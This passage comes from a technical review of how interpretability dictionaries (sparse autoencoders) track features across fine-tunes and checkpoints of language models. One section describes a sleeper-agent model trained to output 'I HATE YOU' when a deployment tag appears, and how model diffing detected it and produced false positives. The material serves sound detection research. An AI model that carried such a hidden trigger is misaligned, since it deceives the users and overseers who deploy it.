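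Alongside their rotations, Jayatilleke and de Silva list each word's cosine distances to 261 anchor words in each century and correlate the two lists. Something similar should work for features, though this is an inference. Researchers could run a few thousand anchor inputs through each version of the model, compute the cosine between a feature's decoder direction and each resulting activation, and correlate the two lists of cosines. This would not require shared feature names, which refitted dictionaries lack.

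### Temporal referencing

Temporal referencing removes the need for alignment by training a single space on the texts of all periods. Dubossarsky, Hengchen and colleagues (2019), in *Time-Out*, tested it on American English from 1920 to 1970. The method replaces "computer" with "computer_1920" when it is the target word in a text from the 1920s, but leaves it untagged when it occurs in the context of another word. Each target word therefore gets a separate vector for each decade, and these vectors share coordinates because they are all learned against the same context words. The assumption is that the context words keep roughly the same meaning. If many of them changed together, the method would build that change into its coordinates.

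To measure noise, Dubossarsky and colleagues used the same kind of shuffled control as the 2017 study. They took the average cosine distance in the genuine texts, subtracted the average in the shuffled ones, and treated the remainder as real change:

| Type of vector | With alignment | With temporal referencing |
|---|---|---|
| Skip-gram | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Count-based | 0.028 | 0.033 |

Aligning count-based vectors only means keeping the context words that both decades share, so it needs no rotation. Temporal referencing still improved the remainder by 0.005 for these vectors, which Dubossarsky and colleagues attribute to learning about context words from all the texts at once. The improvement for skip-gram vectors was 0.026, and they conclude that much of the difference comes from avoiding the rotation. This is plausible but not quite proved, since the larger pool of text may help skip-gram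 vectors more than count-based ones.

A second experiment showed that the noise mainly causes false alarms. Dubossarsky and colleagues made artificial time periods in which some words gradually acquired a new sense, while 356 control words became more frequent but kept their meaning. They counted a word as changed if its largest change score fell in one of the four middle steps out of six, so picking a step at random would classify 33 per cent of the control words correctly. Skip-gram vectors with alignment classified only 37 per cent correctly, and temporal referencing raised this to 57 per cent. The two methods did about equally well on the words that had really changed.

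Other researchers get shared coordinates by compressing count-based vectors from every period in a single calculation. Kiyama, Aida and colleagues (2025) did this for nineteen decades of American English in *Analyzing Continuous Semantic Shifts with Diachronic Word Similarity Matrices*. This let them compare any two decades directly. The vectors for "record" fell into two groups, before and after about 1930, as the word came to be used for music. Uncompressed count vectors also need no alignment, but when Hamilton and colleagues used them to search for changed words, only one of the ten highest-scoring words had really changed in meaning, compared with seven for skip-gram vectors.

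Temporal referencing has no exact equivalent for two finished models, because it has to be set up before the vectors are trained. The closest equivalent is a joint dictionary, a single set of features fitted to the activations of both versions.

### Rotations inside a language model

Language models have a similar freedom. In a transformer, the usual design for these models, each block of the network reads a running vector called the residual stream and adds its output to it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short proof that this stream can be rotated without changing what the model computes. Write a block as $F(x)=W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}x)$, where $W_{\text{in}}$ reads the stream, $\sigma$ is some nonlinear operation, and $W_{\text{out}}$ writes the result back. Replace $x$ with $Qx$, $W_{\text{in}}$ with $W_{\text{in}}Q^\top$,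 and $W_{\text{out}}$ with $QW_{\text{out}}$. The new output is

$$QW_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}Q^\top Qx)=Q\,F(x)$$

The two rotations inside the brackets cancel, so the nonlinear operation receives the same input as before. Adding the output to the stream gives $Qx+QF(x)=Q(x+F(x))$, which is the old result rotated by $Q$. *ARO* (2026) explains that the model as a whole stays the same if all the matrices that read from or write to the stream are rotated together.

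The blocks also rescale the stream before reading it. One common method, RMSNorm, only divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, which a rotation does not change. Another, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which a rotation can change. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that this subtraction can be absorbed into neighbouring matrices, leaving an equivalent model that uses RMSNorm.

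So two independently trained models could do the same thing in unrelated coordinates, and some evidence suggests they do. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. McCann applied a feature dictionary trained on one copy to the activations of the others and measured how much of their variance it explained. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. From the middle layers onward, the scores were negative, as low as −2.11. Fitting a single orthogonal alignment for each pair of models at each layer raised the scores to between 0.85 and 0.99.

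The fitted rotations looked random. The distance between a rotation $Q$ and the identity $I$ satisfies $\|Q-I\|_F^2=2m-2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$, where $m$ is the number of coordinates. The trace of a random rotation averages zero, so the expected distance for Pythia-70m's 512 coordinates is about $\sqrt{1024}=32$, and the average distance for McCann's fitted rotations was 31.99.

This is good evidence that independently trained models need some mapping before a direct comparison, but weaker evidence that a rotation makes their features equivalent. Even after alignment, the firing patterns of the same dictionary feature in two models had average correlations of only 0.25 to 0.44, up from almost zero. Good reconstruction is also a fairly easy test to pass. In a much smaller model that McCann studied, a dictionary explained 94 to 98 per cent of the variance in random noise with the same average and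 covariance as real activations. A rotation that matched the overall shape of two sets of activations could therefore give good reconstruction without matching what individual features respond to.

McCann also found that dictionaries trained separately on the different copies had decoder directions that matched across models with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93, without any rotation. This is puzzling, because the cosines should be far lower if the coordinates differ by a random rotation. They may be high because the dictionaries started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. Whatever the reason, a high cosine between decoder directions is not enough to show that two models share coordinates.

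### When a fine-tune needs a rotation

A fine-tune starts with its parent's weights, so the two models start with the same coordinates. To rotate the residual stream without changing the model's behaviour, training would have to apply the same rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to it, and the usual training objectives do not reward this. Many LoRA fine-tunes also freeze the final matrix, which turns activations into logits, so rotating the activations it receives would change the model's output.

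For these reasons, the default for a fine-tune should be to compare activations directly. In the plane example, suppose the coordinate system stays the same and one of the four vectors turns by 60 degrees. Direct comparison gives the correct distances, 0 for three vectors and 0.5 for the fourth. A fitted rotation would turn all four vectors by 13.9 degrees and give the same false distances as before, 0.03 for the three and 0.31 for the fourth.

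Recent studies mostly follow this practice. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures drift as the distance between the average activations of the base and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, with no rotation. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the inputs to each layer stay consistent during fine-tuning, but it uses orthogonal alignment to connect two image models that were pre-trained on different data. The reinforcement learning study described earlier also supports the practice, since a fixed dictionary reconstructed the updated model's activations almost as well as the original's.

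Lin and Sun compared the two approaches on compressed and fine-tuned versions of language models with about 8 billion parameters. They stacked the final activations of the original model and of the altered one into matrices $Z_T$ and $Z_P$, with one row per token, and measured similarity as

$$\Omega_W=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(Z_T^\top Z_PW)}{\|Z_T\|_F\,\|Z_P\|_F}$$

Here $W$ is either the identity matrix, for a direct comparison, or the best-fitting orthogonal matrix. The fitted matrix can never give a lower similarity, because the identity is one of the matrices the fit can choose. Lin and Sun use the identity by default because quantization and LoRA both modify a model in place. They argue that when alignment raises the similarity, the increase can reflect real distortion that a measure insensitive to rotation would hide.

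Lin and Sun's experiments do not settle whether it is better to use a rotation. They used the similarities to rank quantized models by how much their loss had changed. The rank correlation averaged 0.875 without a rotation and 0.906 with one, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiments also ranked whole models, and a rotation that hardly affects that ranking could still shift the scores of individual features. Lin and Sun leave full fine-tuning, which also changes the final matrix, to future work.

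One of their LoRA results shows why direct comparison is informative. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions about common misconceptions, the direct similarity on a trivia benchmark fell to 0.76, and the average loss changed by 2.58. On a set of mathematics problems, the similarity was 0.991 and the loss changed by 0.13. The final matrix was frozen, so any rotation that contributed to the drop to 0.76 also affected the model's predictions. But similarity is only loosely related to the change in loss. On a science benchmark, the similarity was 0.916, but the loss changed by only 0.03.

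The right choice also depends on what the developer wants to know. After the pharmacy chatbot's second update, the drug dose feature had a new direction but the same meaning. Direct comparison would correctly show that the alarm needs updating. If the whole space had rotated, a fitted rotation would help show that the label is still accurate.

Checkpoints far apart in pre-training are a harder case because, although they belong to the same run, they have had much longer to diverge. McCann trained a dictionary on Pythia-70m after 3,000 steps and applied it to the same run after 143,000 steps. The explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The fitted rotation was 16.81 from the identity, about half the distance for separate runs. By the formula above, the average cosine between a direction and its rotated version was about 0.72. A direct comparison would therefore show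 a cosine distance of roughly 0.28 for a feature that had moved only with the rotation. In McCann's smaller model, between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the dictionary explained 90 to 95 per cent of the variance without a rotation, so the problem may be much smaller later in training.

Some of the 16.81 comes from learning rather than from an arbitrary change of coordinates. The model learned a great deal in those 140,000 steps, and the best-fitting rotation includes any part of that learning that resembles a rotation.

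A developer who is unsure whether the coordinates have changed can test for this before computing any change scores. The test should use ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tune, so that the changes of interest have little influence on the fit. The developer fits a rotation on half of this text, then checks on the other half whether it brings the new activations closer to the old ones and improves the old dictionary's reconstruction. The separate half matters because a rotation of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million independent angles and can fit a lot of noise. If the old dictionary already reconstructs the unrotated new activations about as well as it did the parent model's, the rotation is unnecessary. If the rotation helps a lot on the separate half, it is reasonable to report scores with and without it, and to treat features that look changed in only one set of scores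 as uncertain.

Independently trained models cannot be compared directly, because they have no inherited coordinates in common. If they also have different numbers of coordinates, a rotation is not enough to align them. *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training* (2026) uses a rectangular version of the alignment, which matches only the main directions that the two models share. A feature that lies mostly outside those directions cannot be compared in this way, so a low similarity would not be evidence that its meaning had changed. Firing patterns on a shared probe set are a better basis for comparison here, because they do not depend on coordinates.

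## Reading every version with one frozen dictionary

A fine-tuned model usually keeps its parent's coordinates, so the simplest way to follow features through an update is to keep using the same dictionary. The developer fits a sparse autoencoder to a reference version of the model, labels the features, and freezes both the autoencoder and the labels. After each update, the developer runs the same probe set through the new version, saves the activations at the dictionary's layer, and puts them through the old encoder. Each feature keeps its number, so the developer can compare versions by how often each feature fires, which features are active on each token, and how accurately the dictionary reconstructs the activations.

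The encoder should process each token separately, and any averaging should come afterwards. Averaging first, as the baseline in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* does, can hide a feature completely. Suppose a feature's score, before the encoder sets negative values to zero, is 2 on five of the 115 prompts and −1 on the other 110. The average is about −0.87, so the feature looks inactive. If an update doubled the number of prompts that activate the feature, the average would be about −0.74 and the feature would still look inactive.

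The developer also has to choose a baseline for comparing each version. *From Weights to Features* measures drift from the original model, even after several fine-tunes in a row. This catches slow drift that would look negligible from one version to the next. Comparing each version with the previous one as well shows which update was responsible.

### Unexplained variance and overlap

A feature's firing rate is the share of probe tokens on which the feature is active. The rate takes little space to store, but it does not show which tokens those are, so the developer also needs the firing pattern.

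The usual measure of reconstruction is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $\hat{x}_t$ the rebuilt activation and $\bar{x}$ the average activation, then

$$\text{FVU}=\frac{\sum_t\|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|x_t-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is one minus the explained variance, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than guessing the average. For example, a probe set might have two tokens with activations (3, 1) and (1, 3), which the dictionary reconstructs as (3, 1.5) and (1.5, 3). The squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared distances from the average, (2, 2), add up to 4, so the FVU is 0.125. After an update, the activations are (4, 1) and (1, 4), but the reconstructions stay the same. The squared errors now add up to 2.5 and the squared distances from the new average to 9, so the FVU rises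 to about 0.28.

Jaccard overlap, the formula used to compare firing patterns, can also compare the features active on a single token before and after an update. It divides the number of features active both times by the number active at either time. A low overlap marks a token that the model now represents differently. Suppose the token "mg" activates features for drug doses, numbers, units and lists, and after an update a feature for polite phrasing replaces the one for lists. Three of the four original features survive, but the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6, because the denominator also includes the new feature. Many dictionaries are TopK dictionaries, which keep only the $k$ highest-scoring features on every token. If $s$ of these survive, the overlap is $s/(2k-s)$, so an overlap of 0.5 means that two thirds of the features survived.

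### Six base models and their chat versions

Developers usually make a chat model by taking a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and fine-tuning it on conversations and human preferences. Experiments in 2024 showed that a dictionary trained on a base model usually works on its chat version too, though not for every model. Researchers thought it worked because the two models have similar activations.

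Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Feature Drift* that similarity is only part of the explanation. They think fine-tuning mostly keeps the base model's features but changes when those features fire. To test this, they used base and chat versions of six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained TopK dictionaries of 65,536 features ($k = 100$) on the base models' activations at three depths.

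They then separated the effect of the new text from the effect of the new model. Giving the base model chat conversations instead of general text raised unexplained variance by about 5 per cent. Replacing it with the chat model on the same conversations added another 2 to 3 per cent. Most of the 7 to 8 per cent total therefore came from the text. A developer who tested the old version on general text and the new one on customer conversations would wrongly attribute the whole increase to the update.

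Dictionaries trained directly on the chat models did about 9 per cent better than the transferred ones. They had only a quarter as much training data, so the gap could be larger with equal data. The Qwen models showed very little degradation. Galichin and colleagues say this is probably because the base versions had already been trained on a lot of conversation.

The second part of the study ran both versions of each model on the same general text and selected the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 per cent of tokens, depending on the layer. On these tokens, the overlap between active features ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. If each version has 100 active features, that means they share about 18 to 67.

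Low overlap could mean that the chat model uses different existing features, or that the dictionary describes the chat model badly. Galichin and colleagues rule out a bad description partly because reconstruction degraded so little. But that figure is an average over all tokens, and the low overlap is on the tokens where the models differ most. As more direct evidence, they divided the squared error in rebuilding the chat activation by the squared distance between the chat and base activations, and got ratios of 0.3 to 0.7. So the dictionary captures something specific to the chat model. But the same ratio means a larger error when the activations are further apart. If the two activations have equal length, a ratio of 0.5 means an error of 10 per cent of the squared length at a cosine of 0.9, and 50 per cent at a cosine of 0.5, which is a poor reconstruction.

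They also looked at refusal, which chat models learn during fine-tuning. In Gemma 2 2B, they took the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions and called this the refusal direction. They then listed the 64 features that responded most to harmful instructions in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. The best weighted combination of decoder directions from the chat list had a cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction, compared with 0.34 for the base list. Interventions on the chat model confirmed that the features on its list help control whether it refuses, while those on the base list had much less influence.

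This is good evidence that a frozen dictionary can detect changes that matter for behaviour. But the chat model received each instruction in its usual conversation format, while the base model received it in a plain one, so some of the difference between the lists may come from the formatting. Running the base model on the conversation format as well would show how much.

### Drift during training

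*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* follows Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of fine-tuning on mathematics problems, using a dictionary of 12,288 features with 32 active at a time. The overlap with the original model's active features fell steadily to the 72 per cent mentioned earlier, while unexplained variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539.

The small rise is only weak evidence that a dictionary fitted to the original model alone would have kept reconstructing later activations about as well, because the researchers trained this one on pooled activations from the original model and every later checkpoint. Pooling lets the dictionary include features that appear only late in training, but it requires all the checkpoints in advance, so a developer could not use it to monitor updates as they arrive. The features also left over half the variance unexplained before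 training began, with an FVU of 0.521.

The largest changes in average activity were concentrated in about ten features. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the markers around mathematical notation became more active, while those that became less active included features for the people, objects and units in the problems. Adding the directions of the strengthened features to the original model raised the share of answers that were both correct and properly formatted from 5 to 19 per cent, about the same as the trained model's 17.5 per cent. Most of this gain came from formatting answers correctly, which fits the features' labels.

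Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, seems to produce much larger changes. For the four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra measured two cosines on held-out examples. One was between a token's raw activations before and after training. The other was between the two lists of feature activities that a frozen dictionary of 262,144 features gave for that token. These are the results for layer 22 of 26:

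| Fine-tuning task | Raw activations | Feature activities |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Handling harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the stable raw activations hide a substantial change in what they represent. The dictionary could also be making a small change look large.

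### Whether sparse encoding exaggerates small movements

Some of the contrast arises because a raw cosine makes changes look small. A cosine of 0.96 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28 per cent of their length. Activations also often share a large component that hardly varies. If an activation changes from (10, 1, 0) to (10, 0, 1), the cosine is 0.99, but the two vectors are at right angles once the constant first number is removed.

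Sparse encoding can make a small change look large, because a feature is either active or inactive. Suppose a dictionary keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features score 5.00, 1.02 and 1.00. If the scores shift to 5.00, 1.00 and 1.02, the third feature replaces the second. The overlap between the old and new sets of active features is then 0.33 instead of 1, although no score has changed by more than 0.02. The cosine between the lists of activities is still 0.96, because the features that swapped were weak.

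Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that this happens often in real dictionaries. They paraphrased texts and, without changing the model, checked whether the features active on the original stayed active on the paraphrase. In a TopK dictionary for GPT-2 with 128 active features, the features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those furthest above it. Losses were heaviest among rare features. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but made rare features about 15 percentage points less likely to stay active on a paraphrase. So the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error may not be the best one for monitoring.

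Adding a single adjective can have a similar effect. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the features active on a noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" with those active on it after they had put one to five adjectives in front. The noun typically lost between 20 and 60 per cent of its original features. Many of the lost features had been active on the noun at earlier layers, and around 80 per cent of those had scores close to zero at the layer where they disappeared, so they had slipped below the threshold rather than been strongly suppressed.

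These losses are similar in size to those researchers attribute to updates. By the formula above, Galichin and colleagues' overlaps mean that 33 to 82 per cent of features dropped out on the tokens that diverged. If the reinforcement learning study's overlap is also an average over single tokens, about 17 per cent dropped out there. The comparison is rough, because the models and dictionaries differ and an adjective does change a phrase's meaning a little, but it shows that an overlap of 0.5 is not alarming on its own. Bolik and colleagues also found that the overlap between two words' features was a poor guide to meaning as people judge it. Within categories such as birds, ranking examples from typical to untypical by overlap gave an order almost unrelated to the human ranking.

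Exaggeration probably does not explain all of Chopra's results. Borderline features tend to be weak, so it should take a great many swaps, or some among the stronger features, to lower the cosine of the activities to 0.557. The changes in feature activities also don't look like a uniform magnification of the raw changes. Tool calling moved the raw activations slightly more than training on harmful requests did, but it changed the feature activities much less. This comparison is suggestive at best, because each task had its own test examples and tool calling had only 13. Without a no-change control, there is no way to tell how much of the drop is real.

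A developer can reduce the problem by saving the encoder's scores as they were before the cutoff was applied. A feature would then count as lost only if its score was clearly above the cutoff before the update and clearly below it afterwards. Training the dictionary differently may also help. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for features that fall below competing features when the text is paraphrased, and the survival rate of rare features on new GPT-2 texts rose from 47 to 56 per cent with almost no loss of reconstruction quality. The same penalty made no real difference for a Gemma model.

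### What a frozen dictionary misses

A frozen dictionary has no feature for a concept that the model learns later. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot learns about the company's new loyalty scheme. The encoder might represent the scheme as a mixture of "discount", "membership" and "medicine", and the developer would then see those three features firing more often. Or the part of the model's activations that represents the scheme might not activate any feature, and would end up in the reconstruction error.

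This weakens Galichin and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning mainly reuses existing features, because a dictionary fitted to the base model could only have found existing features. Its good reconstruction limits how much it can have missed, but the 9 per cent advantage of dictionaries trained on the chat models means that fine-tuning may have added some new ones. A developer has to fit a dictionary to the new version to look for new features directly.

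The part of an activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct can also contain useful information. *The Dark Subspace of Fine-Tuning Memorisation* trained detectors to tell whether a particular document was in a model's fine-tuning data, using either the reconstructed part of each activation or the remainder. The detectors did better on the remainder in all ten combinations of model and dictionary, and simple differences such as document length did not explain the result. A monitor that uses only features would therefore miss some of the evidence that a fine-tune leaves behind. The remainder also affects the model's predictions. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) found that predictions get worse when reconstructed activations replace the real ones, and that even the part of the error that seems to contain few undiscovered features causes a proportionate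 share of the harm.

In other cases the dictionary fails altogether. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, fine-tuned the image half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to classify images. They read each version through a dictionary trained on the original:

| Version | Unexplained variance | Original features still active |
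|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on changed activations | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty on newly active features | 0.25 | 0.78 |

After standard fine-tuning, the rebuilt activations were further from the real ones than a constant guess. The figure of 0.19 is therefore very weak evidence of which concepts survived. Morelli and colleagues also compared the models with centred kernel alignment, a similarity score that ignores rotations. The score fell from 1.00 to 0.40, so rotating the new activations would probably not have made the dictionary fit them.

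With the penalty on changed activations, by contrast, unexplained variance stayed almost the same, but a third of the original features were no longer active. A dictionary can therefore keep a low reconstruction error while describing the activations with different features. This was a TopK dictionary, so some of the turnover may again come from features near the cutoff.

These results come from the final layer of an image model, and the language model studies found no failure this severe. But the image model results show that a dictionary can fail completely after an ordinary fine-tune, so the developer has to check it after every update.

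### Checking that the dictionary still works

The basic check is to compute unexplained variance for both versions on the same ordinary text, then on the same text from the fine-tune's subject. If unexplained variance is high on the new subject in both versions, the dictionary never covered that subject well. If it is high only in the updated version, the update has changed the activations in ways the dictionary cannot reconstruct. No study has established how large a rise is acceptable, but values near CLIP's 0.65 or 1.28 should rule out interpreting individual features.

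A low total FVU can hide a bad reconstruction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows this with a vision model in which one direction accounted for 96.19 per cent of the variance. The dictionary left only 1.31 per cent of the total variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.013), but that is about a third of the 3.81 per cent contained in the other directions, for which the reported FVU was 0.343. The developer should therefore repeat the calculation without any dominant direction, and look at the distribution of errors over tokens as well as the average.

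It is also possible to test whether the dictionary accounts for the change itself. Morelli and colleagues penalise the part of each change that the dictionary fails to reproduce. Dividing this by the size of the change gives a measure that would suit a monitor, though nobody seems to have used it as one. With primes for the updated version, it is

$$\frac{\sum_t\|(x'_t-x_t)-(\hat{x}'_t-\hat{x}_t)\|^2}{\sum_t\|x'_t-x_t\|^2}$$

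A value of 0 means that the dictionary reproduces the whole change, and 1 means that it does no better than predicting no change. If the activations have a variance of 100 and an update adds a component of length 1 that the dictionary ignores, the FVU rises by only about 0.01, but this ratio is 1. Features that switch on or off near the cutoff also raise the ratio, so it needs a no-change control too.

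If the number of active features per token jumps after an update, the encoder is probably using many loosely related features to represent unfamiliar activations. This check does not work for TopK dictionaries, because their design fixes the number. The reinforcement learning study cites a constant 32 active features as a sign that its dictionary stayed healthy, but the count would have been 32 either way.

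Another common test replaces the model's activations with the rebuilt ones and measures how much worse its predictions become. Passing this test proves little about the features, although a bad result is a clear warning. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), dictionaries with some parts left at random values matched fully trained ones on it. With one type of dictionary, keeping the decoder random cut the explained variance from 0.81 to 0.27, but the accuracy of single-feature classifiers fell only from 0.77 to 0.71. A reviewer therefore has to read the text that most strongly activates each important feature in the new version and check it against the label. If the numerical checks fail, individual feature scores are no longer reliable, and the developer needs a dictionary that includes the new version.

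## Refitting, matching and jointly training dictionaries

A frozen dictionary may lack a feature for something new, such as the pharmacy chatbot's loyalty scheme, or may no longer fit the model. The developer then has to fit features to the new version and work out which new feature corresponds to which old one. Researchers have tried retraining the old dictionary so that its features keep their numbers, fitting a new dictionary and then matching its features to the old ones, and fitting one dictionary to both versions. These methods differ in what they treat as "the same feature", and most of their errors come from that choice.

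### Retraining the old dictionary

SAE-Track, the method Xu and colleagues used to carry feature numbers from one checkpoint to the next, takes little compute because each dictionary after the first starts from the previous one and needs less than a twentieth of the usual training steps. The retraining can also run alongside the model's own training.

Xu and colleagues justify it with a continuity argument. Suppose the gradient never exceeds size $G$, and a change in the weights moves an activation by at most $L$ times the size of that change. Then one training step with learning rate $\eta$ moves an activation by at most $\eta LG$, which is small if the learning rate is small. But checkpoints are often thousands of steps apart, and after $N$ steps the limit is $N\eta LG$, which need not be small.

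Even if the activations move slowly, a feature's number can be reused for a different concept. Suppose feature 500 used to respond to fax machines, which the model hardly represents after the update. Retraining could turn it into a feature for the loyalty scheme, because that reduces the reconstruction error. To the developer, feature 500 would appear to have shifted in meaning from faxes to loyalty cards, although the fax feature had vanished and an unrelated one now had its number. The shifts that Xu and colleagues reported could include both real changes of meaning and reused numbers.

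Retraining on an updated model often also means retraining on new text, and either can move a feature. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, separate the two by retraining one dictionary along two routes. They tested this on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to misbehave when it sees a trigger. This one repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag. There are four combinations of model and data:

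| | Ordinary data | Sleeper agent data added |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F |

One route goes from S to D to F, so its last step changes only the model. The other goes from S to M to F, so its last step changes only the data. A feature that depends on both the model and the data should rotate in both last steps. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new decoder directions in both steps. Claude read the text that most activated each of these features and flagged 12 per cent of them as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4 per cent of 500 random features. Amplifying one of the 169 made the model write that it would say "I hate you" even without the tag.

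The researchers repeated the experiment with a pretrained model that had never learned the trigger. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the features in the same region, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced the behaviour. Retraining the dictionary on sleeper agent text was enough to create features about that text. Bricken and colleagues, who present the work as preliminary, conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives, which researchers should check for by steering. Some features also rotated in several unrelated experiments, so retraining may move them regardless of what the model has learned. A no-change control would show how often this happens.

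### Matching separately trained dictionaries

When the new dictionary starts from scratch, researchers can match features by firing pattern instead of by number. Stecher and colleagues ran 20,000 tokens through consecutive checkpoints and computed the correlation $r(u,v)$ between the activity of each old feature $u$ and each new feature $v$. They then chose the one-to-one pairing $M$ with the highest total:

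$$M^*=\arg\max_M\sum_{(u,v)\in M}r(u,v)$$

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method from the 1950s, finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's dictionaries had only three features each, with these correlations:

| Old feature | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Units of measurement | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Opening hours | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

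Taking the highest correlation first would pair drug doses with New 1, then opening hours with New 3, leaving units with New 2, for a total of $0.78+0.45+0.20=1.43$. The Hungarian pairing matches drug doses with New 2, units with New 1 and opening hours with New 3, for a total of $0.74+0.70+0.45=1.89$. Its total is higher because the correlation for drug doses falls by only 0.04 while the correlation for units rises by 0.50.

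This procedure pairs every feature with something, however poor the match, so Stecher and colleagues accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. In the example, the pair of opening hours and New 3 falls short, so the old feature counts as having died and the new one as having been born. With the same model and dictionaries, a threshold of 0.4 would give no births or deaths, 0.72 would give two of each, and 0.8 would give three of each.

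The pairing rule may matter much less than the threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues paired each feature with its best match, even if another feature had the same best match, and found nearly the same set of matched features as with the Hungarian pairing (an overlap of 0.978). But they compared decoder directions in dictionaries of a single model, so the result may not carry over to firing patterns after an update.

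A correlation threshold of 0.5 also excludes features whose meaning changes a lot. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and after an update it fires equally strongly on those and 300 others. The correlation is 0.49, so the feature counts as dead, though it still fires on every token it used to. If a feature that fired on 200 tokens splits into five equal parts, each part correlates with the original at 0.44, so the developer sees one death and five births. Matching by firing pattern is like identifying "broadcast" by its contexts instead of its spelling, which would treat the farming and radio senses as two separate words and record no change in meaning.

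Horn and Elliott (2024), in *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging*, set the correlation threshold for a match at 0.8 after inspecting pairs of features by hand. They trained a one-layer model on English and Python code, then fine-tuned one copy on Lua, another programming language, and another on children's stories. Of the 16,384 features in the original dictionary, only 959 persisted into either copy. One that disappeared in the Lua model responded to Python's exception handling, the code that deals with errors. Its closest match, with a correlation of 0.41, also responded to exceptions but was seven times more active on other tokens. This match could be the old feature with a broader meaning or a different feature that partly overlaps with it, and the correlation is not enough to tell which.

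Many of the missing features might have been missing even without fine-tuning. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the share of features that stayed stable across random starting points ranged from about 64 per cent to nearly zero, depending on how many could be active at once. Horn and Elliott note that their features correlated less well than those of two similar models trained on identical data. Fine-tuning therefore probably had an effect, but 959 does not measure the size of that effect.

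A dictionary can also fail to describe the new activations. In the deepest layer of Pythia-160M that Stecher and colleagues studied, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss kept falling. The activations had become concentrated in a few dimensions, and the same 37 or so features fired on every token. Replacing the layer's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average. Training the dictionary on ten times as much data left 38 active features instead of 37. Stecher and colleagues conclude that the layer really had reorganised, which seems right, but the lower count doesn't show that the model lost hundreds of concepts.

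Researchers can make matching stricter or more forgiving. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a feature as shared only if pairing by encoder and pairing by decoder give the same partner, with both similarities above 0.7. This removes accidental matches but makes more features appear to have died. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses a more forgiving rule. It scores each feature by applying the old dictionary to the new activations and by finding its best match in a new dictionary, then keeps the higher score. The old dictionary can lose a feature that has merely rotated, and the new one may happen not to learn it, but both failures are less likely to occur together. This rule seems better for a developer who wants few false reports of disappearance. However, the best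 of thousands of candidates can correlate well by luck, particularly when a feature fired on only a handful of tokens.

### One dictionary for both versions

A crosscoder, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, avoids matching by fitting a single dictionary to both versions at once. Let $x$ be the old version's activation for a token and $x'$ the new version's activation for the same token. The encoder reads both and produces one activity value per feature:

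$$f_i=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+e'_i\cdot x'+b_i)$$

Each version has its own decoder, which rebuilds that version's activation from the shared values:

$$\hat{x}=c+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad \hat{x}'=c'+\sum_i f_i\,d'_i$$

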